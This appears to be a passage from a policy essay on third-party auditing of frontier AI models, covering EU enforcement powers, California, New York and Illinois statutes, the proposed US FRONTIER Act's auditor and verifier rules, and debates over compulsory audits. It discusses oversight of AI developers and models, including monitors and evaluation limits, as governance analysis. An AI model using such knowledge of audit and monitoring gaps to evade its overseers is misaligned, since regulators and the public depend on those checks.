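Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw the model from that market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

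The power to appoint experts matters more to outside practitioners than the fines do. An expert the Commission appoints does not need the developer's invitation and has less reason to fear losing the next one. That would remove much of the pressure METR described in its footnote on the OpenAI investigation. The Commission still has to find experts who don't depend on the same companies for their other work.

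### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 lets companies and members of the public report potential critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), but it does not give outsiders access. The law also protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company that used no third parties could comply by saying so. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

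Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. These laws might help a developer or a customer find a competent auditor, but they don't require a developer to look for one. MLex (2026) contrasts this approach, which builds the infrastructure for audits, with Illinois's decision to require them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws in both states.

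New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the Illinois statute of July 2026 a significant step beyond the laws of the other two states, because developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must then publish a redacted report, and the state will create a way for members of the public to report incidents. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can seek them.

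Illinois cannot regulate the whole country, but a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws are now similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Only one of those laws covers audits, and it has not yet been tested.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026 that would go much further. It takes up one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September either (Saxena,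 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets different duties for two sizes of developer, measured over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
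| Outside check | An annual audit | The annual audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Question for the outsider | Has the company followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |

Under the revenue test, a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would need neither an auditor nor a verifier, although the government could still issue an emergency order against it.

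The bill would give auditors timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably need. The developer could require them to work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. It could pay them, but not on terms that depended on the results, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would still choose its auditor, so the bill does more to prevent bribery than to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

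The rules for verifiers come closer to what the Belfer Center researchers want. A verifier would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first. The developer would have 14 days to say in writing what it had done or would do about each recommended correction, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether it considered that adequate. The department could order another assessment to check whether the developer had made the corrections. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model, even if the developer used it only internally.

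The public would see less of this than the government would. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report and describe and justify what it had removed, but the bill's rules on verification do not require it to publish its reply. Even if Congress passed the bill and companies repaired every flaw, the Belfer researchers might still find few documented responses. The duty to reply would also apply only to the licensed verifier's findings, so an academic who published the same flaw could still get no reply.

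Under the bill, federal and state attorneys general could challenge excessive redactions, and a senior Commerce Department official could read the full text and decide whether the bill allowed the redactions. The verifier could not start a challenge itself.

Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, small nonprofits might refuse the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful. The bill relies instead on licensing. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make.

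### Whether to make audits compulsory

Companies already promise some outside assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic for committing to third-party audits in its safety framework, but finds that companies' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. The industry prefers to decide for itself when to use outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), for example, describes practices for using them "where appropriate". A company can also drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

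Critics worry that compulsory audits would become box-ticking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Box-ticking is especially likely when an audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, because a vague framework is easier to follow. Such an audit still has some value. For example, OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after an alert, and an auditor could at least have asked what the rules required them to do.

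Brundage and colleagues share this worry and would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. The FRONTIER Act addresses it by having verifiers judge whether the framework is adequate, and by revoking the licences of verifiers whose methods have become obsolete.

Another objection is that audits favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more revenue. At a hypothetical $5 million each, three annual audits would take 1.5% of the AI budget of a developer that spent $1 billion over those three years, but only 0.15% for one that spent $10 billion. The bill's sponsors reply that it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, in the words of Representative Scott Franklin in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Even 1.5% would hardly decide whether a company survives. The effect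 on auditors may be more serious. A consulting firm with thousands of staff can get through a licensing process more easily than a nonprofit with 20, and AI auditing could end up in the hands of a few large firms, as financial auditing did. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of verifiers, their independence and the barriers to entry, which would at least make any such concentration visible.

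The hardest objection to answer is that the law may demand more than evaluators know how to do. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of the field. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asks how the access that companies have promised can produce useful results. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of each. METR, which has had some of the best access of any evaluator, doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably revealed a high risk. A certificate from a less experienced verifier could give people more confidence than the evidence justifies.

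Supporters of audits answer that other industries did not wait for perfect methods, and that auditors improve by auditing. Their argument is persuasive for questions evaluators can already answer, such as whether a company tested the version it released, whether its monitor was running and whether it made the repairs it claimed. Congress or the states could require audits of those facts now. On the larger question of whether a model is safe enough, a law could require verifiers to state how uncertain their judgement is and what evidence would change it. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to describe limits on their access and on their ability to assess the framework, but an evaluator with complete access may still not know whether the model is safe enough.
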